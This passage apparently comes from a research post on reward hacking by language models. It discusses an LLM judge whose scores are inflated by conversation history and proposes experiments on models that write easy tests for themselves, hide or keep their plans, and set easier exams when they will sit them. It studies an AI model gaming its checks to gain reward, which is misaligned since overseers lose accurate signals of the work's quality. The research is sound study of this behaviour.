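When Jane Pan and colleagues had a fresh copy of the judge score the essays without any history, its scores stayed close to the human ones. This counts against their suggestion that the author and judge share blind spots because they are the same model, so the author drifts towards essays that both misjudge. An essay that exploited a blind spot of GPT-3.5 should have received an inflated score from the fresh copy too. The inflation seems to depend on the history, perhaps because a judge is more likely to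 rate a new version as improved when its context includes its own requests for changes. To test this, researchers could present the original essay, unchanged, as the result of five revisions.

The author in this experiment was not trained on the judge's scores, so the result isn't evidence of steering. It does suggest that a model trained on scores from a judge that reads the whole conversation could gain reward by shaping the conversation instead of improving the essay.

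### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test whether anchor spans help a model by blocking it from reading them once it has written them. They would also need to block other passages of equal length and predictability for comparison, since any gap in the context might lower the quality of the output. A larger drop in quality when the anchor spans are blocked would be evidence that they help.

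Showing that a model's plans and notes affect its later text would not explain why the model writes them. To test whether they depend on reward, researchers could continue reinforcement learning on two copies of the model, with a small penalty for every token. One copy would keep access to its plans and notes, while the software would hide them from the other before it wrote its answer. If the plans persist in the first copy and disappear in the second, their effect on later text sustains them. If they are only an imitated style, they should be about equally common in both.

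Reversing the link between a passage and its reward could show whether a model writes the passage out of habit or chooses it by working out the consequences as it writes. For example, a model that was rewarded for writing easy tests could be told that a separate set of thorough tests will now determine its score, with a bonus for every fault its own tests reveal. If it works out the consequences, it should switch to writing thorough tests at once, whereas a habit should persist until further training removes it. The experiment also needs a control model that has learned to imitate the first model's tests without ever being rewarded for them. If both models respond to the new rule in the same way, the response comes from general skill at following instructions and not from training by reward.

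| Change to the experiment | If the model works out the effect on reward | If reward has strengthened a habit | If the software's selection is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce that a passage will be hidden later | It stops writing the passage or moves the content elsewhere | It keeps writing the passage | No change |
| Announce that the reward has been reversed | It changes its text at once | It changes only after more training | It changes only if the software selects differently |
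| Keep outputs at random instead of the best ones | Its text still favours the score | Its text still favours the score | The score stops rising |

Testing for generalisation requires a task that looks different from the training task but has the same structure. For example, a model trained to write tests and then code could be asked to set a history exam and then sit it. If it has learned only to write simple programming tests, its exam should be about as hard as one set by an untrained copy. If it has learned that easy criteria lead to high scores, its exam should be easier when it will sit the exam itself than when someone else will.
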